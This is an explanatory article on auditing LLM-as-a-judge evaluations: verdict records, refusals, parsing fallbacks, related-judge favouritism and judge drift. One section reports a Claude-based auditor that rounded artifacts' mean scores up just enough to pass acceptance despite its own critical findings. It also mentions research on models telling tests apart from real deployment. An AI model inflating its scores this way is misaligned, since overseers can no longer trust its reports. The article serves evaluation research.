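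The final score must include the items that the judge didn't decide. Suppose a judge is confident enough to decide 80% of the items, and 75% of those answers are good. People grade the other 20% and find 40% of them good. The model's score is 0.80 × 75% + 0.20 × 40% = 68%. Counting only the items the judge decided would give 75%. That figure is higher because the judge tends to be confident about easier items, which the graded model is also more likely to get right.

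## What a verdict record holds and what it leaves out

A verdict record is everything the evaluator stored about one verdict. To check a doubtful verdict, a person needs to know what the judge received, what it wrote and how software turned that into a grade. Some records hold only an item number and a grade, such as "17, pass", which is enough to calculate a pass rate but not to check it.

### A full record beside a bare one

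In this made-up example, a customer asks a shop's chatbot how long they have to return an opened item, and a judge grades the reply against the shop's returns policy:

| Field | Bare record | Full record | Question that needs this field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | 17 | 17, second of three gradings | Does the judge repeat its verdict? |
| Graded answer | – | "You have 30 days", with the chatbot's version | Would a person grade the same answer differently? |
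| Reference | – | Full text of the returns policy | Did the judge have a correct source? |
| Judge | – | Model, dated version and provider | Did a change of judge move the score? |
| Prompt | – | Full text as sent, with the rubric | Did the rubric ask for the right thing? |
| Settings | – | Temperature 0, reasoning on | Can someone else repeat the grading? |
| Raw output | – | "The policy allows 30 days. GRADE: C" | Did the parser read the judge correctly? |
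| Outcome | – | Readable verdict | Is this a verdict, a refusal or a fallback value? |
| Parsed result | pass | pass | What is the score? |
| Reasons | – | "The policy allows 30 days" | What did the judge overlook? |
| Confidence | – | 90%, stated by the judge | Which verdicts should people check first? |
| Later changes | – | None | Did a person or a second model overrule the judge? |

The policy allows 30 days for unopened items and 14 for opened ones, so the verdict is wrong. Anyone with the full record can find the mistake by comparing the stated reason with the policy, and can then look for the same mistake in other verdicts. Anyone with only the bare record would have to grade the chatbot's answer again, and the new verdict might differ for reasons unrelated to that answer.

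The judge's version matters because a newer version may grade the same text differently. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) found this with language models that review scientific papers, and the drift persisted under three changes to the prompt and the client software. An evaluator who accepts papers above a certain score would therefore need to recheck that cut-off for each version. The judge's confidence can also become impossible to recover. *Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards* (2026) switched to a newer judge for some extra runs because DeepSeek-V3.1 no longer returned log-probabilities.

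A verdict record needs both the score and the verdict, because the verdict can't always be worked out from the score. In *Better Deck or Different Judge?* (2026), a study of slide decks for bankers, Claude Opus gave each deck a total score and a verdict. A cut-off of 70 points reproduced 86% of 153 verdicts but got about 21 wrong. Decks with 56 to 79 points could get either verdict.

The parser may be a language model. In *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a test of national-security risks, Gemini 2.0 Flash reads each judge's free text and extracts a verdict and a reason for every question. The prompt requires exactly as many verdicts as there are questions, so if a judge skips one, the parser has no permitted way to report the gap. The stored reason is the parser's version of what the judge wrote, so checking it requires the judge's raw output.

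### Why reasons are missing

Evaluators often don't ask the judge to explain its verdicts. *Not All Needles Are Found* (Ebrahimzadeh and Salili, 2026) tested how well four models answer questions about facts hidden in a very long story. GPT-5-mini graded 30 answers per call, using a prompt that ruled out explanations and included the instruction "Output only the grades, one per line". The study needed 26,160 verdicts. A person regraded 60 of them and agreed with 59, so the judge was probably accurate. At that error rate, though, about 440 verdicts are wrong, and nothing in the judge's output would help anyone find them.

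Sometimes asking for a reason before the verdict would interfere with the measurement. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried to make simulated safety tests harder to distinguish from real use. In one version of their method, a model classifies a partial conversation as a test or a real deployment. The prompt tells it to "Respond with ONLY" a letter, because the method uses that letter's log-probability and any text written first would change it. The researchers then ask for a critique in the same conversation, so the model gives its reason only after the verdict.

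Cost is a weaker reason for leaving out the judge's explanations in a study of this size. If each of the 26,160 verdicts included an 80-token explanation, the judge would write about 2.1 million more tokens, which would cost about $21 at $10 per million. The expense and delay matter more in reinforcement learning, where a judge may grade millions of answers and training has to wait for the grades.

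Judges also write reasons for their grades, but the software saves only the grade. Some reasoning never reaches the evaluator. In Ahlqvist and colleagues' transcripts, Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning was always readable, Opus 4.8's appeared only as summaries, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes showed neither reasoning nor a summary. These were the models under test, but an evaluator who used them as judges would presumably face the same limits.

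Finally, researchers may keep full records and publish only totals. Ahlqvist and colleagues released their prompts, test instructions and the summary numbers behind their figures. Other researchers can use these to repeat much of the grading, but they can't look up individual verdicts. Privacy is one obstacle to publishing more, since volunteers donated some of the transcripts for internal use only.

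### What papers report

*Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (2026) counted how often papers in that field describe the language models they use. About 92% name the model, but only 16% give its exact version. About 70% print the prompts word for word. The review covers all uses of language models, not only judging, so the rates for judges may differ.

The best figures on human checks come from medicine. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found 36 studies that involved human experts, with a median of three evaluators each. Across all the studies it reviewed, the median was two and the lower quartile was zero, so at least a quarter had no human evaluators. In some studies, the experts only looked over a sample of the judge's output without grading the same items, so sensitivity and specificity can't be calculated from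 their checks. A second review, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), warns that incomplete descriptions of rubrics, judge prompts and validation samples may have affected its coding of the studies.

### What evaluation software stores

Good tools do much of this automatically. Inspect, for example, keeps outputs that contain no readable grade. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes a package that reads Inspect's logs and uses judges to label what an AI agent was doing at each stage of a long task. For each judgment, the package stores the judge, the repetition number, the answer, the stated confidence and any refusal or failure. If a second model reviews the label, the package also stores the original label, the proposed one and whether the software made the change.

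Transect calculates agreement only from usable votes, so if two of three judges refuse and the third answers, agreement is 100%. Readers can tell from the number of usable votes that only one judge answered. When a judge skips part of a transcript, the software carries the previous label forward and marks it as filled. Without that mark, readers could mistake the label for a judgment.

Even this record has gaps. By default, the judges see at most 300 characters of each message, so a reviewer who opens the full transcript may read evidence the judges never received. The version number on the stored tables identifies their format but not the software release or the analysis settings. The package also has no dedicated field for recording whether anyone has checked the labels against expert judgments. Pilditch and colleagues advise users to keep the transcripts, settings and custom code along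 with the results. People can then re-examine the stored verdicts without rerunning the judges, which might produce different labels.

### Failed parses in a debate between judges

In the debate experiment by Yang and colleagues, where unreadable first-round outputs counted as votes for answer A, two judges compared pairs of answers from LLMBar and then exchanged rebuttals for up to three rounds. The table shows how much more accurate the final verdicts were than the first-round ones:

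| Judges | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B and GLM-5.1 | 31.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B and MiniMax-M2.7 | 30.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B and mimo-v2-pro | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-4B and GLM-5.1 | 24.3 |
| Two judges from one family, or two of the strongest | 0.5 to 5.0 |

The arguments may have helped the judges find the right answer, or the weaker judge may have adopted the stronger one's verdict. The fallback rule, an automatic vote for A, could also have produced part of the gain. That vote would be right about half the time if the order of the answers was balanced. When the judge gave a readable verdict in a later round, accuracy would rise even if neither judge had persuaded the other.

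The fallback rule probably explains only part of the rise for Qwen3-4B and GLM-5.1, which went from 65.4% to 89.7%. For repaired votes to account for all 24 points, roughly 61% of the first-round verdicts would have to have been unreadable, which seems too many. If 20% were unreadable, repairs would account for about eight points. The true share is unknown without the raw outputs or a flag for failed parsing.

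The flag would have let the researchers compare the two rounds using only pairs where both verdicts were readable, and the raw outputs would have let them run a better parser over the old text. Later rounds have a similar problem. An unreadable output left the previous verdict in place, so a judge whose output failed looks the same in the record as one that repeated its verdict.

Even if debate caused the whole gain, it may not be worth using, because GLM-5.1 alone scored 90.0% on LLMBar, slightly more than GLM-5.1 and Qwen3-4B scored by debating.

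*Better Deck or Different Judge?* shows more careful record-keeping. Its researchers checked the parsed scores against the raw responses and did not fill in missing totals. They also listed what they excluded, including 21 scores from pilot sessions and one truncated response, so readers can see that they didn't quietly drop inconvenient results.

### When the judge gives no verdict

A judge may also refuse to grade. Ahlqvist and colleagues asked two judges to rate 893 test transcripts on qualities such as how openly the simulated user showed harmful intent. Claude Opus 5 declined 126 of them, or 14%, and GPT-5.6 Sol declined nine. Most of Claude Opus 5's refusals were on transcripts about cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so its verdicts were missing mainly on the topics where a safety evaluation matters most.

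The researchers normally averaged the two judges' ratings, and used one judge's rating alone when the other declined. If GPT-5.6 Sol typically rated transcripts one point higher than Opus 5, the transcripts that Opus declined would score half a point too high compared with the rest, and dangerous topics would look different merely because Opus hadn't rated them. For the study's main measures, the researchers instead dropped a judge's score for a test under every method in the comparison if that judge had refused the test under any of them. That keeps the comparison fair, but the result covers fewer of the sensitive topics.

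Refusals can go unnoticed when software averages only the scores it has. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Portuguese-language model, Claude refused to score two of the six safety questions, whatever the graded model had answered. The safety average therefore covered only four questions, but the original report didn't show this. Every model lost the same two questions, so the models were still compared on the same set. The researchers added the number of scored items and refusals to each result.

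Missing verdicts can change which judge looks better. In *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models follow the rules of research integrity, people labelled 997 responses. GPT-5.5 graded all of them and agreed with the human majority on 90.8%. Claude Opus 4.7 returned 973 valid verdicts and agreed on 91.5% of those. If the 24 missing verdicts count as failures to agree, its agreement rate falls to about 89.3%, below GPT-5.5's. Opus would have had to agree with the human majority on about 15 of the 24 to match GPT-5.5.

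Rerunning a judge may not recover missing scores. DeShong and colleagues reran the missing items for their local judges at temperature zero, and the same outputs were missing again, which they attribute to problems reading the responses. The missing scores were concentrated in certain judges and measures and, for one judge, in longer prompts. The remaining scores therefore cover only the responses that every judge could handle.

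*JudgeSense* (2026) tests whether rewording a prompt changes a judge's verdict, and treats verdicts, refusals and malformed outputs as separate outcomes. It calculates consistency only from pairs in which the judge gave a verdict for both wordings, and separately reports how often the judge refused just one. Counting a refusal as a disagreement would imply that the judge gave two conflicting verdicts, when it gave only one or none. Counting refusals as a third label would be worse, because a judge that refused everything would get a perfect consistency score. The benchmark also compares judges on the items that all of them answered.

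### What a stated reason shows

An explanation supports a verdict if someone who read only the explanation would expect that verdict. It caused the verdict if a different explanation would have led to a different verdict. A record can show support directly, but showing causation takes an experiment.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, used a language-inference model to work out which verdict each explanation implied. Even when the judge disagreed with the human label, its explanation implied its own verdict 65.8% of the time, and human checks suggest the true share is higher. A coherent explanation is therefore weak evidence that the verdict is right. Gemini 2.5 Pro's explanations matched its verdicts most often, at 86.9% over all its verdicts. Claude Sonnet 4's matched 70.9% of the time but covered more of the points people had made.

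A mismatch is more informative, because it shows that the explanation or the verdict is wrong. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) looks for failing verdicts with an explanation that the code is correct, and passing verdicts with an explanation that it is incorrect. GPT-4o checks for these mismatches and is instructed to ignore whether the code works. This check is also a model's verdict, so it can be wrong.

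In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had judges write a critique before the verdict, after it or not at all. In seven of eight settings, critiques written after the verdict, too late to influence it, matched it more often than critiques written before it. A close match is therefore weak evidence that the critique led to the verdict.

Putting the verdict first also gave the most accurate verdicts in five of the eight settings, although many evaluators ask for reasons first in the hope of better verdicts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a bad critique and then follow it. Their judges, Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B, were fairly small. They measured accuracy against the majority vote of three larger models. One of these, GPT-OSS-120B, belongs to the same family as GPT-OSS-20B and also checked whether critiques matched verdicts.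 GPT-OSS-20B can also reason before it replies, so even a critique written after the verdict may repeat reasons the model had already worked out.

Writing the reason before the verdict doesn't make it the cause of the verdict either. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), which proposes a framework for studying judges' invented justifications, reviews earlier experiments in which a hint in the prompt changed a model's answer but the written reasoning didn't mention the hint. Similarly, a judge with position bias that picks whichever answer comes first may praise answer A's clarity in one run and answer B's depth when the order is swapped. Each explanation supports its verdict, even though the order of the answers determined both verdicts.

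An evaluator can test a stated reason by changing what it refers to. If a judge fails a report for citing no source, the evaluator can add a suitable source and have the judge grade the report again. A second failure would suggest that the missing source wasn't decisive, though the judge might have found another fault.

A judge's stated reasons can reveal a problem with the rubric that verdicts alone would not show, even when it is unknown whether those reasons affected the outcome. In *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents summarise medical evidence, one criterion penalises an answer for citing a source as if it supported the conclusion. The judge applied the penalty 29 times. In 18 of those cases, its explanation noted that the answer had described the source as indirect or as background. Whether such answers deserve a penalty depends on what the rubric's writers meant,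 and the researchers left that decision to physicians.

### Critical findings and rounded scores

A judge can correctly identify problems and still give a score that doesn't reflect them. In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) tested this with an auditor, a Claude-based agent that reviews research artifacts. These are structured packages of a study's claims, code, results and failed attempts. They planted five errors in each of 23 artifacts. The auditor listed the problems it found, rated their severity and scored each artifact from 1 to 5 on six qualities, such as whether the evidence was relevant to the claims.

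It found 95 of the 115 errors, including every claim that cited a non-existent experiment, was too broad for its evidence, or recommended an approach the artifact itself recorded as a dead end. It also detected 21 of 23 missing falsification criteria, which state what result would disprove a claim, but only 5 of 23 experiments that pointed to a non-existent claim.

The scores didn't follow from these findings. The auditor rated the dead-end claim as critical in 22 of the 23 artifacts but did not lower the matching score to the level the rubric prescribes. In 17 of the 23, it also rounded the overall mean up just enough to reach the acceptance threshold. For example, suppose acceptance requires 3.8 and the six scores are 4, 4, 4, 4, 3 and 3. Their mean is 3.67, but the auditor reports 3.8 and accepts the artifact. A reader can find this error by recomputing the mean, but only if the record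 includes all six scores as well as the verdict.

### Computing the verdict by rule

Liu and colleagues propose that language models should produce findings and that a fixed rule should determine the verdict, such as rejecting any artifact with a critical finding. This would prevent the rounding, and anyone could recalculate the verdict. Evaluators could also try a different rule on the stored findings without calling the judge again, as Asgari and colleagues did when they allowed one failed check instead of none.

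Stored findings also show which checks are doing the work. When one or more checks fail an output, Asgari and colleagues divide responsibility equally among them:

each failed check's share = 1 / number of checks that failed the output

The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, divides a joint result among its contributors. If three checks fail a good report, each gets a third of the blame. If only one check fails a flawed report, that check gets full credit, and removing it would let the report pass. The researchers used this measure to examine 186 checks that language models had deleted while revising rubrics. Of these, 78 had caught a flaw that no other check caught, and only two had helped to fail a correct output. The calculation needs one human pass-or-fail label for each output and the judge's answer to every check, so it can't be done from a record that keeps only the final verdict.

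But a rule can't correct the findings themselves, so it would also have missed the 18 unlinked experiments that the auditor missed. Liu and colleagues suggest using an ordinary program to find these, since that only requires matching identifiers. Their test also didn't measure how often the auditor reports problems that don't exist, and a rule that rejects an artifact for one critical finding would turn each false critical finding into a wrong rejection. The judge still chooses the severity of each finding, so it could be lenient there instead of in the score, for example by labeling "critical" problems as "major".

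Rules also apply a badly written check without exception. On RAGTruth, one of Asgari and colleagues' checks prohibited conclusions that go beyond what the source directly supports. It rejected 21 or 22 of 40 answers that human annotators accepted, because answering a question from several passages usually requires some inference.

A rule therefore works well when each check has a clear answer and the evaluator has tested the checks on labelled examples of both good and bad work. For less precise criteria, the evaluator can store the judge's overall verdict beside the calculated one and have people review the items where the two verdicts differ.

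## How to audit model-graded results

An audit lets an outsider check whether a reported score supports the claim made from it. Suppose a judge passes 66% of one model's answers and 62% of another's. An evaluator can claim from the verdicts alone that this judge passes more of the first model's answers, but must also know how often the judge errs on each model to claim that the first model is better.

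Developers validate a judge before using it by comparing its verdicts with human labels. They monitor it during use because both the judge and the answers it grades can change. Outsiders who re-examine published results are limited to what the evaluator recorded.

Netflix monitors a model judge that approves short explanations of why it recommends a title. During trials, the judge graded hundreds of thousands of explanations a week. According to FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026), a Japanese technology blog's summary of a Netflix post, people regrade about 300 a week, and Netflix retunes the judge if it drifts from their labels. If those 300 are a random sample, a fall in agreement from 95% to 90% would be just large enough to detect by comparing one week with the next. Detecting a fall from 95% to 93% would take almost four weeks of labels both before and after the change.

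Monitoring can also produce too many false alarms. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes 21 judges that check MagicSchool's classroom AI tools for problems such as risks to student safety. At first, only 0.6% of their flags were correct, so analysts had to read about 170 to find one real problem. False alarms easily outnumber real problems when failures are rare. If one message in 10,000 is bad, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of good messages raises about 100 false alarms for each bad message.

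MagicSchool began to count a message as a failure only when repeated runs all failed it, chose a judge model for each check and made the rubrics more lenient. Precision rose to 49%, and the judges still caught every case in a synthetic set of severe failures. That set can't measure how many milder failures the judges now miss because of the more lenient rubrics.

### Four proposals compared

Norman and colleagues' Minimum Viable Validation Protocol has five steps to complete before using a judge. Yang and colleagues list the contents of a minimal audit trail for published results, and Fiedler's checklist is for reports that use verdicts to estimate a model's accuracy. Google's method, which Lagonsin (2026) describes in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, is to repeat the grading, compare the judge with human experts, and use several judges.

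| Check | Norman and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Fiedler | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | Kappa or a similar statistic | No item | Sensitivity, specificity and J, with intervals | Chance-corrected agreement |
| Repeated runs | At least three, at temperature zero | Error correlation, for panels | Say whether intervals include them | Yes, with score variance |
| Swapped order | Yes | Yes | No item | Named as a risk |
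| Answer length | Low priority | Padding test | No item | Named as a risk |
| Several benchmarks | At least two | No item | No item | No item |
| Several judges | No item | Number of votes and their correlation | No item | At least two models |
| Ties and unreadable verdicts | No item | Counts and fallback rule | No item | No item |
| Uncertainty | No item | Paired tests and intervals | Intervals and what they cover | No item |
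| Correction for judge errors | No item | No item | State whether and how | No item |
| Lineage | No item | No item | No item | Named as a risk |

Three of the four require a comparison with human labels, but they disagree on the statistic. Norman and colleagues and Google prefer agreement corrected for chance (kappa), while Fiedler wants the two error rates. Fiedler's choice is better for comparing models because kappa also depends on how often the graded model is right. A judge that accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 80% of wrong ones has a kappa of 0.71 on a model that is right 60% of the time, and 0.39 on one that is right 95% of the time. An auditor who saw only the kappas might conclude that the judge handles the second model worse, although its error rates are the same.

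The proposals also conflict on answer length. Norman and colleagues no longer treat it as a leading concern in ordinary pairwise comparison, while Yang and colleagues ask for a test with padded answers. The test takes little effort and the effect of padding varies between judges, so an auditor may as well run it.

The most serious conflict is over agreement between judges. Google suggests that consensus between two models can help teams notice when grading deteriorates, without immediate human review. *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. Yang and colleagues want the correlation between judges' errors reported alongside the number of votes. Two judges' outputs also correlate when both are accurate, so the correlation between their errors is more useful, but measuring it requires human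 labels.

Some of the checks are also too weak. Norman and colleagues' last step requires a judge with a consistency above 0.95 to have a position bias below 0.10. That limit applies to the judge's net tilt toward one position, which can be small even when many verdicts flip after the answers are swapped, as it was for MiniMax M2.7.

None of the four proposals requires an evaluator to declare lineage. A judge could pass all of Norman and colleagues' steps and then grade models from its own family, and Google's two judges could be closely related to each other or to the graded model. Fiedler's proposal comes closest, because separate error rates for each model can reveal the effect of favouritism, though not its cause. The proposals also lack a rule for a judge that changes during a study, and none requires evaluators to hide which model wrote each answer from the people who label it.

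### Guidance from official bodies

Official bodies have begun to publish guidance on automated evaluation. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards agency NIST asked for comments by 31 March 2026 on its draft AI 800-2. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the draft's practices are voluntary. An outsider therefore can't insist that a company follow them.

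The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives advice on designing, running and debugging evaluations that are graded automatically, "often by an LLM". It lists consistency across models as an advantage of these evaluations, but this applies only to the procedure, and the judge's error rates can still differ from one model to another.

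NIST has also published statistical guidance. The trade publication Executive Gov reports that the guidance highlights generalized linear mixed models, which can quantify uncertainty more precisely if the analyst specifies them correctly. Such a regression can include a term for whether the judge and the graded model are related, similar to the one in the child-safety study *CAREBench*.

Pilditch and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute warn that an analyst's choices of judge, rubric and statistical test can each seem reasonable and still lead to a finding that nobody can reproduce. Their tool Transect uses categories fixed in advance and can test whether a judge's labels change when the categories are renamed but keep their definitions.

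### One audit worked through

In this made-up example, a company claims that its model A is better than a competitor's model B. A judge model from the same family as A passed 66% of A's answers to 2,000 prompts and 62% of B's. A also won 56% of head-to-head comparisons, in which the judge always saw A's answer first. The four-point lead in pass rates has a margin of error of about three points, so it isn't just luck in the choice of prompts.

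The auditor records that the judge and model A belong to the same family, that model B comes from another company, and that neither company discloses whose outputs it trained on. The auditor also decides in advance to accept the claim only if the 95% interval for A's lead, after correcting for the judge's errors, is entirely above zero.

**Draw the sample.** The auditor picks 250 of the 2,000 prompts at random and takes both models' answers.

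To keep the labeling blind, someone removes the model names and the judge's verdicts, puts all 500 answers in the same format and shuffles them. Two people then label each answer independently, and a third settles disagreements.

**Estimate error rates for each model.** The labels give these results:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers the judge passes | 135 of 150 | 135 of 150 |
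| Bad answers the judge passes | 30 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity | 70% | 80% |
| Judge's pass rate | 66% | 62% |
| Share of good answers | 60% | 60% |

In the sample, the whole lead comes from ten extra bad answers (4% of 250) that the judge passed for A. Applying B's error rates to both models would have increased the lead to 5.7 points.

It's tempting to conclude that the judge favours A, but 100 bad answers per model are too few to show it. The 95% margin of error for a specificity of 0.8 is:

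1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.078, or about 8 percentage points

The margin is 9 points for A's specificity of 0.7 and 12 points for the difference between the two, but the observed difference is only 10 points.

PPI++, which combines the human labels with the judge's verdicts on the other 1,750 prompts, estimates A's lead at zero, with a margin of error of about seven points. This calculation treats the two sets of answers as independent, but both models answered the same prompts, so a paired analysis would probably give a somewhat narrower interval.

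**Swapping the order of the answers** shows how much of a win rate comes from position. A's reported win rate was 56%, but A wins only 49% of the head-to-head comparisons when B's answer comes first. The average over both orders is 52.5%, so position accounts for 3.5 of the six points above 50%.

The auditor reruns the grading with a second judge that has no known relation to A, B or the first judge. The second judge passes 62.4% of A's answers and 62.0% of B's. Of B's 100 bad answers, each judge passes 20. Of A's bad answers, the first judge passes 30 and the second passes 21. Only the first judge passes 12 of these, and only the second passes 3. If the judges were equally lenient towards A, a split at least that uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time. Comparing the judges gives better evidence of favouritism than comparing the models, because both judges graded the same answers.

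The evidence doesn't show that A is better or that the models are equal, since either could still lead by several points. The company can drop the claim that A is better, report that it found no clear difference, or pay for more labels. With about 850 labelled answers per model, the margin of error would be about four points.

### How many labels an audit needs

To halve a margin of error, an auditor needs four times as many labels. The cost also depends on how often the graded model fails, because an auditor who samples at random has to label many good answers to find enough bad ones. This table assumes a specificity of 0.8:

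| Bad answers per model | Margin of error | Labels needed if 40% are bad | Labels needed if 10% are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±16 points | 63 | 250 |
| 100 | ±8 points | 250 | 1,000 |
| 400 | ±4 points | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| 1,600 | ±2 points | 4,000 | 16,000 |

In the example, two people spending five minutes each on each of the 500 answers would need about 83 hours between them. That would cost about $2,500 at $30 an hour, or about $42,000 at the $500 an hour that an oncologist may charge. Rerunning every comparison with the unrelated judge takes 8,000 calls, which cost about $80 at 2,000 tokens per call and $5 per million tokens.

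An auditor can start by swapping the order of the answers and trying a different judge, since both checks take little work. If a model's lead disappears after either change, the published verdicts alone don't support the claim that it is better. If the lead remains, the auditor still needs human labels, because two judges can make the same mistakes.

Choosing which answers to label can also save money. Unell and colleagues calculate that *Metric Match*, a method for making that choice, saves up to $1,041.67 in expert labeling costs on one medical dataset, but it isn't designed to give separate error rates for two models.

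### When a related judge is acceptable

Many developers use the same model in their product and as its judge. hamel.dev's *Can I use the same model for both the main task and evaluation?* (2025), part of a guide for practitioners, says this is usually fine. The judge does a different task, which should be a narrow yes-or-no check, and it needs high sensitivity and specificity on human-labelled examples kept out of its development. Since adding another provider can take a lot of work, the guide recommends trying a different model only if the judge doesn't match the labels well.

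This makes sense for a developer who is testing successive versions of one product. If the judge wrongly passes 20% of bad answers from both the old and the new version, it can still show which is better. The argument is weaker when a related model competes with an unrelated one, because good results on the first reveal nothing about the judge's errors on the second. A related judge is then acceptable under these conditions:

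- The question has an answer that people can settle, such as whether a reply states the correct refund deadline. "Is this reply helpful?" leaves more room for a shared taste in style.
- The labels come from a random sample of every model in the comparison, and the labellers don't know which model wrote each answer.
- The possible differences in error rates are too small to produce the claimed lead.
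- The developer repeats the check when the judge, the prompt or a graded model changes.

The third condition is the hardest to meet. If 40% of each model's answers are bad, a ten-point difference in specificity produces a false lead of four points. If only 5% are bad, the same difference produces a false lead of half a point, but a ten-point difference in sensitivity produces one of 9.5 points. So for a check that nearly every answer passes, the main danger is that the judge marks good answers from the unrelated model as bad.

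A narrow question doesn't remove favouritism by itself, as Pombal, Rei and Martins found with rubrics. The guide also advises starting with the most capable models available, but even those don't remove the need for the labels. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a research summary from the National University of Singapore, shows that a model's Elo rating doesn't predict how well it catches bad outputs.

### When the judge changes during a study

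If a company grades model A with one version of a judge and model B with the next, a change in the judge can look like a difference between the models. Recording the version helps, but Norman and colleagues warn that providers sometimes update hosted models without notice. An evaluator can detect such changes by having the judge grade the same set of answers at the start, middle and end of the study.

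The 500 labelled answers from the example would serve well. Suppose two runs on the same day normally differ on 10 of them, but 40 verdicts change after an update, 30 from fail to pass and 10 from pass to fail. The pass rate has risen by 20 in 500, or four percentage points, as large as the lead the company claimed.

The safest response is to regrade every answer from both models with the same version of the judge, which takes no new human labels. If the old version is no longer available and regrading everything is too expensive, the evaluator should compare only answers that the same version graded. Changes to the rubric need the same care. At Netflix, according to FORSMILE, a person has to approve each rubric change before it takes effect, and the company can quickly restore the previous rubric.

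### When the data must stay private

A company may be unable to publish answers that contain medical records or customers' messages, but it can still publish counts. For each model, an outsider needs to know how many good answers the judge passed, how many good answers it failed, and the same two counts for bad answers. With these four numbers, the outsider can recalculate sensitivity, specificity, J and kappa. With the pass rates on the unlabelled answers as well, the outsider can correct the scores. The company can also publish the judge's lineage, the prompt, the fallback rule and the number of missing verdicts without revealing anyone's text.

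An outsider can't tell from counts alone whether the labels are right. The company could give an independent auditor access to a random sample under a confidentiality agreement and have the auditor label it without seeing the original labels. A public set of synthetic examples is a weaker substitute, because the judge may make different errors on them.

Cryptographically secure environments may also help when neither side wants to hand over its material. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that uses them to build trust in benchmarks of proprietary models. In principle, such an environment can run a private model on private questions and prove which code produced the score. If that code includes a judge, the proof would cover its version and prompt, but someone would still have to compare the judge's verdicts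 with human labels.
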